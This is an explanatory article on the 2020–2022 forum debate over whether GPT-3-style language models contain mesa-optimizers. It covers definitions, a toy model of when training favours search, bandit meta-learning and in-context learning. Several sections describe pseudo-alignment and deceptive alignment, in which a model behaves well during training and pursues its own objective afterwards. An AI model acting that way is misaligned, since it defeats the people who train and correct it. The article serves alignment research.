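# Would pretrained language models contain mesa-optimizers? The debate of 2020 to 2022

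## What a mesa-optimizer is, and what a language model is trained to do

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that runs an optimization process of its own, such as a search through possible plans, for an objective that no programmer wrote down. The term dates from 2019. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a very large neural network that could write essays, translate and do some arithmetic, though it was trained only to predict the next piece of a text. Over the next two years, contributors to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much AI safety research first appears, argued over whether such training would produce a mesa-optimizer. The question mattered because a program built to imitate text might then also pursue an objective of its own, which is one much-discussed route to dangerous AI.

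### The 2019 definition

Programmers train a modern neural network by choosing a measure of performance and running an algorithm, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve that measure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call the algorithm the base optimizer and the measure the base objective. They ask what follows if the trained model is also an optimizer.

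"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a model that fits this definition and was itself found by another optimizer, called the base optimizer. The mesa-objective is the criterion the model uses to rank its options. Evan Hubinger explained on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, that the prefix "mesa" is the Greek opposite of "meta". The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, considered as an algorithm, and does not imply that the network contains a separate, smaller agent.

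In his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Rohin Shah gave the example of an algorithm that searches over programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. The algorithm may first find rules of thumb, such as taking the centre or completing a row of two. It may eventually find minimax, a program that works through the possible moves and replies and picks the best move. Minimax is then a mesa-optimizer, and the search over programs is the base optimizer.

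Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, however purposeful its behaviour looks. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably, although only its designer did any searching. By this standard, nobody could settle whether GPT-3 contained a mesa-optimizer just by reading its output. That would require examining its internals, which Hubinger and colleagues conceded would be hard, because researchers understood little of the inner workings of neural networks and had no general and precise definition of "optimizer" to apply to them.

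The worry about mesa-optimizers is that gradient descent selects for good outputs on the training data, and more than one mesa-objective can produce them. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It would score the same whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate expertly to the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned, and the danger is that it stays skilled in a new setting but no longer does what was intended. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans can decide not to have children. At the extreme, a capable mesa-optimizer could behave well in training because it models the training process, then pursue its own objective afterwards. They call this deceptive alignment.

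"Risks from Learned Optimization" did not claim that anyone had built a mesa-optimizer. It said that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous ones, and that it was unknown whether later systems would.

### When training should favour search

Training on tic-tac-toe is unlikely to produce a mesa-optimizer, because a short list of rules is enough to play the game perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues offer two main arguments about which tasks do favour mesa-optimizers, and the first includes a toy model.

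Think of optimization as narrowing down possibilities, and measure it in bits, one bit for each halving of the options. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can spend them tuning the model's heuristics, meaning learned shortcuts from features of the input to an output, or it can spend some of them, f(x), on building a model that performs x bits of search for itself each time it runs. If the environment comes in N varieties and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to be shared among all N, while the search goes in full to whichever variety the model faces. Training should then settle on the x that maximizes

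(P − f(x)) / N + x

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of internal search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 varieties, pure tuning gives each of them 100 bits, and every bit of search would add 1 and take away 5, so heuristics do better. With 100 varieties, pure tuning gives each only 10 bits, while using all 1,000 bits for search gives each 20. In general, another bit of search is worth having if it takes fewer than N bits to build. Diverse tasks therefore favour mesa-optimizers, though the authors call this a sketch that rests on questionable simplifications. One is that building a searcher takes about the same number of bits in any environment. A commenter on the forum version immediately objected that a useful searcher needs a lot of built-in knowledge about its domain. A reply from the authors' side conceded that the number of bits varies,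 but said it probably varies less than the amount of search that different environments demand.

The other argument is that training tends to prefer simple models, and a search procedure plus an objective is a short description of a long and complicated list of behaviours. Turn-by-turn directions through one huge maze take more space than a general program for solving mazes, so a base optimizer that favours a short description length (the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour) might find the general solver even if it trained on a single maze. Whether gradient descent favours simplicity strongly enough to do this became a separate dispute after *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022).

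The remaining conditions are less formal.

- Predicting or dealing with humans may help to produce a mesa-optimizer, since humans often optimize, and a system that can reason about optimization may be able to reuse the same machinery to do it.
- Gradient descent must be able to get there. It moves by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be worth nothing.
- Models that can represent a wider range of algorithms are more likely to include one that searches.
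- A penalty on running time works against search, because it favours answers worked out in advance.
- Memory helps, since a system that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation.
- Restricting the task, or building a search procedure into the system by hand, lowers the pressure to learn one.

### Next-token prediction

Hubinger and colleagues were thinking mostly of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, sees the consequences and receives a reward. They mentioned only in passing that mesa-optimizers might arise in other settings. A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the paper's second section, thought this possibility deserved more attention. The commenter wrote that a pure predictor, trained on sufficiently diverse data with known right answers, could also become a mesa-optimizer, and that the people building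 such systems might overlook this because it sounds counterintuitive.

GPT-3 is a predictor of just that sort. Its training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then looks up which token actually came next and penalizes the model according to how little probability it gave it. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T the total penalty, or loss, is

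L = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Suppose the text is "the cat sat", with each word as one token, and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.2 after "the cat". With natural logarithms, the three penalties are 2.996, 4.605 and 1.609, and the loss is their sum, 9.210. If gradient descent raises the probability of "sat" to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, its penalty falls to 0.693 and the loss to 8.294. The logarithm makes the penalty large when the model gives the right word a very low probability. At 0.001, for example, the penalty is 6.908. The logarithm also means that the model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each word actually comes next. If "sat" follows "the cat" in a fifth of cases, and nothing earlier in the text helps to tell those cases apart, the best probability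 is 0.2.

The text is fixed during this stage of training, so the model's guesses never enter it. Suppose the model gives "slept" a higher probability than "sat" after "the cat". The resulting loss changes its parameters a little, but the next prediction still starts from "the cat sat", because those are the words in the document. A reinforcement learner can improve its score by bringing about situations where it scores well, but a next-token predictor in training cannot steer a story towards an ending that is easy to predict, because somebody else has already written the ending. The model's output becomes its input only later, when people use it to generate text. The software then draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

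### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, during which its parameters stay fixed. GPT-3 is a transformer, like nearly all the language models in this debate. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, then passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each position draw in information from earlier positions, but not later ones, and gives more weight to the ones it scores as more relevant. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each part adds its results to the list it received, so information builds up from layer to layer. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

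This procedure does not generate several continuations and compare them. If a transformer searches, it must have learned to do so within the computation of its layers. A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every prediction, so it cannot keep looping on a difficult next word the way a chess program can search longer on a hard position. It can spread work over more positions, because later positions can use intermediate results from earlier ones. When it generates text, it can also write out steps and use them as input for later predictions.

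GPT-3 meets some of the conditions on the 2019 list that favour search and some that favour heuristics. Its training text is about as diverse as training data gets, people wrote nearly all of it, and the network is huge, all of which should favour search. The fixed depth works like a strict limit on running time, which should favour heuristics, and the network carries no memory from one document to the next. Diversity may also matter less than the toy model implies. The model assumes that every variety of task needs its own policy, but another commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* tentatively suggested that GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, already did well on many tasks with a single prediction policy. The point is fair, since grammar and common knowledge help a predictor with a recipe as well as with a court judgment. In 2020, GPT-3 added a striking degree of in-context learning,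 an ability to get better at a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its parameters, and that set off the first round of the argument.

### Selection and control

All of this assumes that an optimizer is something that searches. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming a link between search and coherent objectives, and that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for such objectives. The alignment researcher Abram Demski took up the issue within weeks. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he argued that people use "optimization" for two rather different things, and that the definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only one of them.

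His example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method for hard search problems. The algorithm constructs a candidate solution, measures how good it is, tries another, and after many rounds returns a single answer. The rejected candidates only use up computing time. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only one path, so it cannot try many and keep the best. It repeatedly reads its sensors and corrects its course, and every correction affects what it can do next.

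The missile is an awkward case for the 2019 definition. It may well track its target with a simple model of the world, and it clearly has a purpose. But if it computes its course from a formula, without comparing options, it has no mesa-objective and is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A plant is not one either, although Demski thought it reasonable to describe plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals. He also pointed out that selection and control can be nested. A chess program controls the course of a game, since each move counts and it cannot take one back, but it chooses each move by selection, examining and scoring a great many. In his view, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

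He did not say that the paper had picked the wrong definition, and he ended by admitting he was still somewhat confused. He argued that, even without any search, a controller could still be a safety problem because it could push hard towards a bad outcome, though probably not through an explicitly planned betrayal. Shah went further and guessed that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control. Some of the later disagreement about GPT-3 came from this same difference in definitions, since people who meant selection by "optimization" and people who meant something wider could give opposite answers about the same network.

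### Doubts about whether capable systems search

The comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* include a long exchange about whether a very capable model would need to search at all. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, combine a learned network with a hand-written tree search. They took this as a sign that heuristics alone are not enough.

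One commenter thought this claimed too much, because search generalizes well only if the system can work out which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. A learned model might do any of these badly. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so its search runs on a perfect simulator. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no such simulator for the video games Dota and StarCraft, yet played them very well with no search built in. The commenter expected that AlphaZero would be strong even without its tree search, and would get stronger with more computing power. One of the paper's authors replied that he believed the network alone was about as good as an International Master, well short of superhuman, and suspected that it was already doing a little search internally. He thought heuristics could achieve some success, but more optimization would always achieve more.

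The commenter's own claim was bolder: "just heuristics" would be enough for any level of performance. That brought a neat counterexample. In this game two players start from an empty string and take turns adding either an "A" or a "B". After each turn the string is replaced by its SHA256 hash, the output of a cryptographic function that scrambles its input beyond recognition. Player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns. Since the hash destroys any pattern that a shortcut could exploit, there seems to be nothing for it but to work through the tree of moves, which has 1,024 endings. The commenter gave way, up to a point, and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, while admitting to having no definition of those. (Later the same commenter wondered whether a network might not get somewhere even with a one-player version of the game, if only by memorizing it.)

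Learning was harder to dismiss, because it is a realistic task that seems to require search. The sceptic replied that humans learn well without doing much real search. Another participant disagreed, having watched a child play logic puzzles. In a new game, the child tried moves at random and backtracked, much like a tree search. With practice she began to see solutions earlier, sometimes at once, but she went back to trial and error when the kind of puzzle changed. The sceptic accepted the example but said that it depended on knowing the rules, and that people usually need another method because they have no good model of the situation to search through.

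No one in the thread could point to a trained network and show which account fitted it. The hash game shows that some problems need search, but it was designed to defeat heuristics, and it doesn't show how much of ordinary text prediction resembles it. The example of the child's puzzles is more useful because it suggests that a system may search at first and rely more on heuristics as it gains experience, so its use of search might depend on how familiar the problem is. The sceptic similarly expected powerful systems to be messy, with broad abilities but no clear division between a mesa-objective and the machinery for pursuing it. The sceptic's model was humans, who are often unsure what their goals are and change them. Such a system would differ from the tidy mesa-optimizer the paper describes, and could be more dangerous or less.

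In January 2020, Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the forum, objected on different grounds, arguing that the failure people worried about did not depend on whether capable models used search. *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (Barnett, 2020) describes a "switch-case agent" that observes the world, decides which of several listed states the world is in, carries out the action sequence stored for that state, and starts again. It never ranks actions by an objective.

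In his example, the agent flies a lunar lander in a simple simulated environment like those used in reinforcement learning research. Landing pads are defined by lying between two flags, but every pad in training is also red, and the agent learns to respond to the colour. If there is red ground to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if it is directly below, it runs both thrusters at 35 per cent. Somewhere with a blue pad and a red crater, the agent will steer competently into the crater. The failure is the same as in the maze with the red doors, except that nothing inside this agent searches for anything. More information would not fix it, because the agent is not mistaken about where the red ground is.

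To answer the objection that such a simple device could never be capable enough to matter, Barnett let the agent call on arbitrarily powerful subroutines, for proving theorems or finding the fastest route to Paris, while the outer loop remained a switch. Hubinger considered this ordinary optimization with an objective that changes according to a switch statement, and he still thought that a model would need real optimization to become robustly capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett replied that you can attach an objective to anything, even a pocket calculator, if you allow enough special cases, and that the description then explains nothing. He thought the choice of description mattered in practice, because a tool designed to find an objective and a search process inside networks would miss his lander entirely. Hubinger thought a fixed switch would be easy enough to spot. He was more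 concerned about an objective that shifts in response to the agent's own optimization, as human goals seem to.

Barnett is right on the narrow point that a model can stay competent in a new setting and pursue the wrong goal without any internal search, as the lander example proves. His argument that heuristics alone can make a model highly capable is much weaker, because he lets the subroutines that make his agent formidable use search. Shah, in a summary he drafted for his newsletter, agreed that powerful agents might need only heuristics, but added that people with other intuitions had not found the post convincing.

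## Summer 2020: does learning from the prompt make GPT-3 a mesa-optimizer?

OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model by writing a task into its prompt, usually with some solved examples, and having it continue the text. Until then, researchers had usually trained a model further for each new task, but these tests left GPT-3's parameters unchanged. Brown and colleagues called the improvement from the examples in-context learning.

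GPT-3 was much better at three-digit subtraction when the prompt included solved examples. Given only the question in plain English, it answered 48.3 per cent of the problems correctly. With one solved example it got 78.7 per cent, and with a long list of them 94.2 per cent. It probably hadn't memorized the answers, because the researchers found only 2 of their 2,000 test problems when they searched the training text. But even with a list of examples, it solved only 9.9 per cent of five-digit subtraction problems, which isn't what you would expect from a network that had learned a fully general procedure.

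Brown and colleagues described training and prompting as two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the parameters over the whole training text. In the inner loop, which runs within a single passage, the model adapts to the passage's contents. This sounded familiar to readers of "Risks from Learned Optimization" because one learning process had apparently produced another. But Brown and colleagues took no position on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks in the inner loop or only recognizes tasks that appeared in training.

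### Gwern and orthonormal on what scale had produced

Gwern, an independent writer who experimented extensively with the GPT models, thought that GPT-3 had learned how to learn, which he calls meta-learning in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay he has since revised. GPT-2 could do common language tasks such as summarizing, but GPT-3 could also follow directions and pick up a new task from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern attributed the difference simply to GPT-3's size and the variety of its training.

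Gwern pictures a large network as many competing sub-models. Early in training, the ones that memorize do best, because a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a real procedure for addition would take up. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so a lookup table is enough. For numbers below 1,000 there are a million, and a table covering all the arithmetic on the internet would be enormous. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the text is one that does arithmetic. Gwern thinks the same thing happens with tasks. If the training text contains very many slightly different tasks, learning each one separately takes more and more capacity, and a sub-model that works out the task from the passage in front of it does better.

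The argument is plausible, but it is a conjecture about the inside of a network that nobody had examined. Other people soon noticed that a sub-model that quickly recognizes which of many known tasks it is facing would win the same competition without learning anything new.

In July, a contributor who writes as orthonormal compared GPT-2 with GPT-3 in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* (2020). Orthonormal suspected that bigger networks of the same design go through something like developmental stages, and that a later model in the series might transform the world without any further conceptual breakthrough. Orthonormal expected planning to be one such stage. GPT-3's stories wandered, but a successor might plan a story to its end, an idea debated separately in September.

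### A network that learns with its weights frozen

This discussion became an argument about mesa-optimizers because of a reinforcement learning result that was already two years old. In August 2020 Adam Scholl, a LessWrong contributor, wrote *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, about an interview with Botvinick, DeepMind's head of neuroscience research. Botvinick's group had trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, on a long series of related problems. After they froze its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, the network still improved as it worked on each new problem.

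Botvinick thought this would happen to any system with a memory, if reinforcement learning shapes how the system uses that memory and the training tasks are related. "In a sense, you can't avoid this happening," he said, in a passage that *The Scaling Hypothesis* also quotes. His group proposed that dopamine similarly trains the brain's prefrontal cortex to run a learning algorithm of its own.

The problems were bandits, named after the one-armed bandit, a casino slot machine. A player has several levers, each of which pays out at an unknown rate, and wants to earn as much as possible from a limited number of pulls. In an easy version with two levers, one pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and a coin toss decides which is which in each episode.

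A good player of this game needs to remember only one number. Start it at zero. Add 1 after a win on the left lever or a loss on the right one, and subtract 1 after a loss on the left or a win on the right. Pull left if the number is positive, right if it is negative, and either one at zero. Each step of 1 multiplies or divides the odds that the left lever is the good one by 9. An episode might start like this:

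| Pull | Lever | Result | Tally afterwards | Chance that the left lever is the good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | Left | Loss | −1 | 10% |
| 2 | Right | Win | −2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | Right | Loss | −1 | 10% |
| 4 | Right | Win | −2 | 1.2% |

Averaged over many episodes, this player wins 50 per cent of first pulls, 82 per cent of second and third pulls and 88 per cent of fourth pulls, and the figure climbs towards 90. The player improves without any change to its weights. Training has fixed them, and so has also fixed the rules for updating the tally and acting on it. The tally is in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, and the memory carries it from one pull to the next. The weights could not usefully store which lever is good, because that changes with every episode.

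So "learning continues after the weights are frozen" is true in a limited sense. The player improves during each episode but starts the next one at 50 per cent again, and it does no better in later episodes than in earlier ones.

### Why reinforcement learning would build a second learner

Abram Demski, who had distinguished selection from control the year before, responded to Scholl the same month with *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020). Among other things, he was puzzled about why the outer algorithm, which already tracks rewards and steers towards them, would build another algorithm inside the network to do the same job. He could think of two reasons. Rewards might come too rarely for the outer algorithm to learn quickly, in which case an inner learner with its own, more frequent reward signal would help. Or, more likely in his view, the outer algorithm might adjust too slowly, or at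 a rate that didn't suit the situation, and the inner one could do better.

Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", gave a broader answer, collected on the forum page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. He thought that gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of events within an episode. They move the weights in small local steps, and the weights that suit "the left lever is good" may be far from those that suit "the right lever is good", whereas activations can jump straight from one to the other.

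Gwern was a little surprised that anyone needed an explanation. He wrote that a narrow algorithm can always be faster than a general one, so there is good reason to expect a general outer algorithm to produce a specialized inner one. His example was Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand. Its designers trained a recurrent network in simulation on a huge range of slightly different hands, and the network learned to adapt to whichever hand it was controlling. He guessed that it adapted several orders of magnitude faster than the outer algorithm could have retrained it. The outer algorithm could also learn a video game, but nobody would use the network for that.

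These explanations all seem right, but they work equally well for the tally above, which makes it harder to conclude that the inner learner is an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

### Whether the bandit player searches

Nevan Wichers had made the same point in a comment on Scholl's post. The network could be following a very simple heuristic, such as choosing at random 10% of the time and otherwise choosing whatever had earned the most reward over the last ten steps. It would not have to consider possible actions and score them with a utility function.

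Rohin Shah was blunter. He wrote that of course the network explores first and then settles on the better lever, because it can't tell which lever is better without trying them. He saw no fundamental difference between this and a network that plays Pong and watches where the ball is. He thought the bandit policy's responses to its observations looked like the emergence of a learning algorithm because researchers had long studied bandits and given the name "learning algorithms" to various ways of solving them. He called the result "~zero evidence" that training puts a search algorithm into a network's weights. If people instead meant only that a trained agent could "learn" without gradient descent, he couldn't imagine an intelligent agent that didn't.

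He was bothered that *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* had received more votes than any earlier post on the Alignment Forum, because he thought what it described followed from basic theory. Another commenter agreed that the post was not new evidence for mesa-optimization but had voted for it anyway.

Scholl still held to part of his claim. OpenAI had trained a network of the same general kind to solve mazes, and he found it hard to imagine how it could find the exits quickly and reliably without something that deserved to be called search. He also thought the DeepMind work should count as some evidence for people who already believed that the prefrontal cortex works the way Botvinick's group proposed and that it searches. The first argument is not very strong, because following one wall will get you out of many mazes without planning. The second depends on assumptions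 about the brain that the bandit experiment doesn't test.

Demski ended up closer to Shah's view than he began. He first called Scholl's post significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, but later added a note reducing this to "a small amount". He admitted in the comments that he hadn't read the DeepMind paper closely and should have expected something as modest as a bandit. He also accepted Wichers's objection, but used the distinction from *Selection vs Control* to say that an inner process that doesn't search could still be a controller.

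He saw two advantages to reserving the word mesa-optimizer for systems that search. Those are the ones that could model the training process and make elaborate plans around it, so they are probably the most worrying. They might also be easier to rule out in theory. If training always found the most efficient solution, it might produce a network that had memorized the answers rather than one that had to search for them.

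Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, disputed the second idea. She had earlier constructed a counterexample in which the most compact circuit for a task still contained a harmful inner agent, and Demski had described that agent as a controller. Kosoy pointed out that her circuit simulates an agent that presumably searches, so the circuit is searching too. A circuit that runs a computation needs to be only slightly larger than the number of steps it runs. A table of answers needs an entry for every possible input, which is about a billion entries for 30-bit inputs, while a search that takes the cube of the input length needs 27,000 steps. Demski conceded that memorizing the answers takes a smaller circuit only when the search takes exponentially long or worse. A forward pass through a transformer is also a circuit of fixed size, so a demand for efficiency does not by itself rule out a search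 short enough to fit in it.

Demski's remaining concern was inner learners that don't search. He thought a learned reinforcement learning algorithm was much more worrying than "a thermostat-like bag of heuristics", because it can adapt to new situations, come up with clever behaviour, and perhaps use a model of the world that the outer algorithm lacks. A commenter, Vaniver, wasn't so sure about the contrast. To him, most reinforcement learning algorithms looked like a thermostat on top of a model, and he thought Demski was underrating what a deep thermostat could do.

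Shah and Mikulik had already discussed, in another thread, how much any of this depends on search. Shah distinguished an agent that generalizes badly in some arbitrary way, an agent that seems to pursue a goal other than the intended one, and an agent with an explicit search procedure, world model and utility function. Readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about the third kind, and he wanted them to worry about the second, whatever mechanism produced it. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted that he often used "mesa-optimizer" in that looser way, "though strictly that's sinful". Evan Hubinger used the strict sense. When Mikulik asked him on another occasion what he meant by the word, he said it meant something "mechanistically implementing search", and that he would probably not count a bag of heuristics.

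### From bandits to text

*Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* also asked why people were excited about bandits when GPT-3 did much the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, another contributor, had said of the DeepMind result that learning with frozen weights was crazy and a big deal for mesa-optimization. Gwern replied that Dactyl did it too, adding "And of course, GPT-3". Yet Demski had seen only speculative remarks about mesa-optimization in GPT-3.

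Demski suspected the difference was mostly tone. An inner learner in a text predictor sounds like more text prediction, while an inner learner in a reinforcement learning agent sounds like something with goals. He called this reasoning "completely spurious" and saw no reason why one should be more of an agent than the other.

His own example was the weather. Suppose a predictor reads weather diaries from two kinds of place. In one, each day's weather matches the previous day's 90 per cent of the time, and in the other it differs 90 per cent of the time. When the predictor starts a diary from an unknown place, it should give even odds that the second day will match the first. If it does match, the odds that the place has steady weather rise to 9 to 1, and the chance that the third day will match the second rises to 82 per cent. These are the same numbers as in the bandit example, and the same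 running tally produces them. The bandit player uses the tally to choose a lever, and the text predictor uses it to choose a probability. If the tally isn't a mesa-optimizer in the text predictor, it is hard to see how it could be one in the bandit player.

Hubinger agreed with Demski that the text case was no safer. He wrote that it had "long been my position" that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". This claim is more about the task than about GPT-3, and he didn't go through the conditions individually. The 2019 list of conditions supports him only in part, since a transformer's fixed depth counts against search. He didn't base his position on the bandit case, where he agreed with Shah that the behaviour was a simple consequence of having to look at observations before acting.

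### Whether one step leaves time to learn

Hubinger's own reason for expecting inner learners was that, in reinforcement learning, the outer algorithm can update the network only after the network has acted. If acting well requires learning something first, the network has to do that learning itself. This argument led to a long exchange between Hubinger and Mikulik.

Mikulik objected that many algorithms can update the weights after every action, and that he would still expect a recurrent network trained this way on bandit problems to learn how to learn. Hubinger replied that even then, each update comes too late to affect the action it follows. More generally, he argued that if every reasonably efficient algorithm that comes close to the best possible policy for a task must carry out some operation f, then a network that comes close to that policy must carry out f too. Gradient descent can't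 carry out f for the network, because it updates the weights only after the network has responded.

Mikulik accepted the logic, provided that the conditions ruled out a network that simply looks up answers stored during training. He objected to the word "learning", which to him meant a lasting change. A change that lasts beyond the current step affects the next one, and by then an outer algorithm that updates at every step could already have made the same change. Hubinger's reason would therefore explain the inner learner only if all the learning took place within a single step, and Mikulik wouldn't call that learning. He asked for an example of a task that needed it.

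Hubinger answered, "How about language modeling?" He argued that to predict what a person will write next, the model has to learn from the prompt what the person is trying to do, and then do it.

Suppose a prompt defines a new operation ⊕ such that a ⊕ b is twice a plus b, and then asks for 3 ⊕ 4. A model that has never seen the definition must extract the rule from the prompt and apply it to get 10. If the answer is a single token, the model can't write out its working first. Gradient descent may have prepared it to follow definitions in general, but not this particular one. Mikulik conceded that he hadn't thought hard enough about language models. He imagined giving some future GPT new mathematical definitions and asking it for original proofs, and agreed that this would take learning in the everyday sense. He still maintained that such learning need not involve an inner reinforcement learning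 algorithm. Hubinger had said all along that he was using the word "learning" vaguely on purpose.

Both sides of the exchange accepted that a competent text predictor has to do some work at prediction time that depends on the prompt. The dispute about mesa-optimizers is over whether that work includes a search. The exchange left this open, because Hubinger argued only that if a task requires search, a network that does well at the task must perform it.

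### Whether a transformer needs a memory

A more solid difference is that GPT-3, unlike Botvinick's network, isn't recurrent, so it has no private memory to carry a tally forward. Memory was one of Botvinick's conditions, and a strict reader could say that GPT-3 doesn't meet that condition.

Demski was inclined to dismiss the objection that GPT-3 lacks memory. For each token, GPT-3 works out again whatever it has "learned" from the text so far, and the lack of memory hardly matters if the results are the same. Gwern went further and wrote, "There's no real difference between a history, and a recurrence." A recurrent memory is a summary of what has happened so far, and usually a lossy one. A large enough network with access to the full history can compute the same summary whenever it needs it. In the bandit game, this would mean recounting the wins and losses before every pull. A context window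 of one token would prevent GPT-3 from learning, just as wiping its memory would for a recurrent network.

Kosoy replied that this holds with unlimited computation but not with limited computation, and she offered a game to prove it. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits. Player B announces a string y and then a string z. B can do well only if y = f(z), where f is a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). If y = f(z), A's reward is the fraction of bits that A's secret string shares with z.

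B should pick z at random so that A can't predict it, compute y = f(z), announce y, and then announce z. A recurrent network can do this by keeping z in its memory while it announces y. A transformer that has just announced y has only the visible history, which contains y but not z, so it would have to reverse f to find z again.

Kosoy almost immediately doubted how much this mattered. If the random bits are part of the input, they stay in the history, and the transformer can use them to recompute z. Gwern kept arguing for several more comments, pointing out that recurrent networks are normally deterministic and asking where hers got its randomness. Kosoy eventually told him that he was "barging into an open door", since she had already conceded that transformers are no worse in this respect. Her example is still correct for a network that makes a random choice that stays hidden, but that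 is very different from learning a task from examples in the prompt.

One participant suggested that the practical difference is that a recurrent network controls what goes into its memory, whereas GPT-3 doesn't control the history it reads. This is certainly true in training. When GPT-3 generates text, it could in principle leave itself notes, though only ones that a human reader could also see. Demski had wondered whether the lack of recurrence would make inner learners less likely to be misaligned, but wasn't sure what to make of the possibility. Hubinger expected the question to become less relevant, because he thought the huge language models of the future would probably have more recurrence.

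### Learning a task or locating it

The strongest objection to calling GPT-3 a learner came from nostalgebraist, a blogger and LessWrong contributor, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). On this view, GPT-3 learned arithmetic in training, not from the examples in its prompt. It uses the examples only to identify arithmetic as the current task, which Demski called "task location".

The subtraction scores fit the idea fairly well. GPT-3 got nearly half of the three-digit problems right with no examples, so examples can't have taught it subtraction from scratch, though they could still have shown it what sort of answer to give. The idea fits some other tasks less well. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, but that it was more likely to be learning some artificial tasks from the prompt, such as unscrambling words or using invented words.

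Demski brought up GPT-3's literary parodies of Harry Potter. The model clearly uses a lot of earlier knowledge to write them and could not do the same in an alien language, but it is also doing something new after very little demonstration. He thought there was a real, though fuzzy, distinction between a system that has a general-purpose learning algorithm and one that only has a very good model of which patterns go with which situations, and he wanted to reserve the word "mesa-learner" for the first kind.

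In the weather example, a predictor that knows two kinds of climate only has to tell them apart. If the patterns also change over time, so that rain and sun sometimes alternate, sometimes come in long streaks and sometimes repeat as rain, rain, sun, the predictor must handle more kinds of regularity. As the number of kinds grows, it may at some point be easier for training to produce one general method of adapting than a separate response to each. Demski thought that this might be the point where the system's adapting counts as mesa-optimization. He didn't explain how to tell when a network has reached that point, and a general method of adapting need not involve search.

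He cared about the distinction because it affects how GPT-3 behaves away from its training data. If GPT-3 only locates tasks, its behaviour can't differ much from what was in that data. If it learns on the fly, training constrains it much less, which leaves more room for it to competently do something nobody intended. He expected larger models to move towards learning on the fly, and this raised his estimate of the danger more than the bandits did.

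After Demski explained this, Shah said that it all seemed reasonable and that he had misunderstood the post, mainly because it relied on the Botvinick result. He couldn't see how else anyone would think about it. Demski said that he had previously imagined mesa-optimization as a black swan, a rare event that arrives without warning, but now expected it to increase gradually. Shah still found the forum's usual way of thinking about mesa-optimization "difficult to inhabit", and warned his newsletter readers of this.

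Another commenter doubted even the fuzzy distinction. Human reasoning could also be described as a very good model of which patterns go with which situations, and neural networks reportedly overtake human understanding fast in fields where people have little experience, such as DNA. The commenter suggested that gradient descent might be the real general-purpose learner, and thought the two kinds of system differed in degree, like warm and hot water rather than water and ice.

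Everyone in the thread was arguing about behaviour, because nobody had looked inside either network, and experiments on how transformers learn from a prompt came later. Demski wasn't sure where GPT-3 belonged on his spectrum. He said he had no idea whether the bandit players that had started the discussion were learning or had just acquired a good model.

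## September 2020: would a next-word predictor learn to look ahead?

People debating the question that summer had rarely described what a search inside a text predictor would look like. "Developmental Stages of GPTs" had raised the possibility that a larger GPT would plan its stories. On 19 September 2020, John Maxwell, another LessWrong contributor, described one form the search could take in *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*. He argued that a model could lower its loss by learning to do something like beam search, a standard method for generating text. Beam search builds several candidates, scores them and keeps the best, so a network that ran it internally would come much closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer than the bandit player's tally does.

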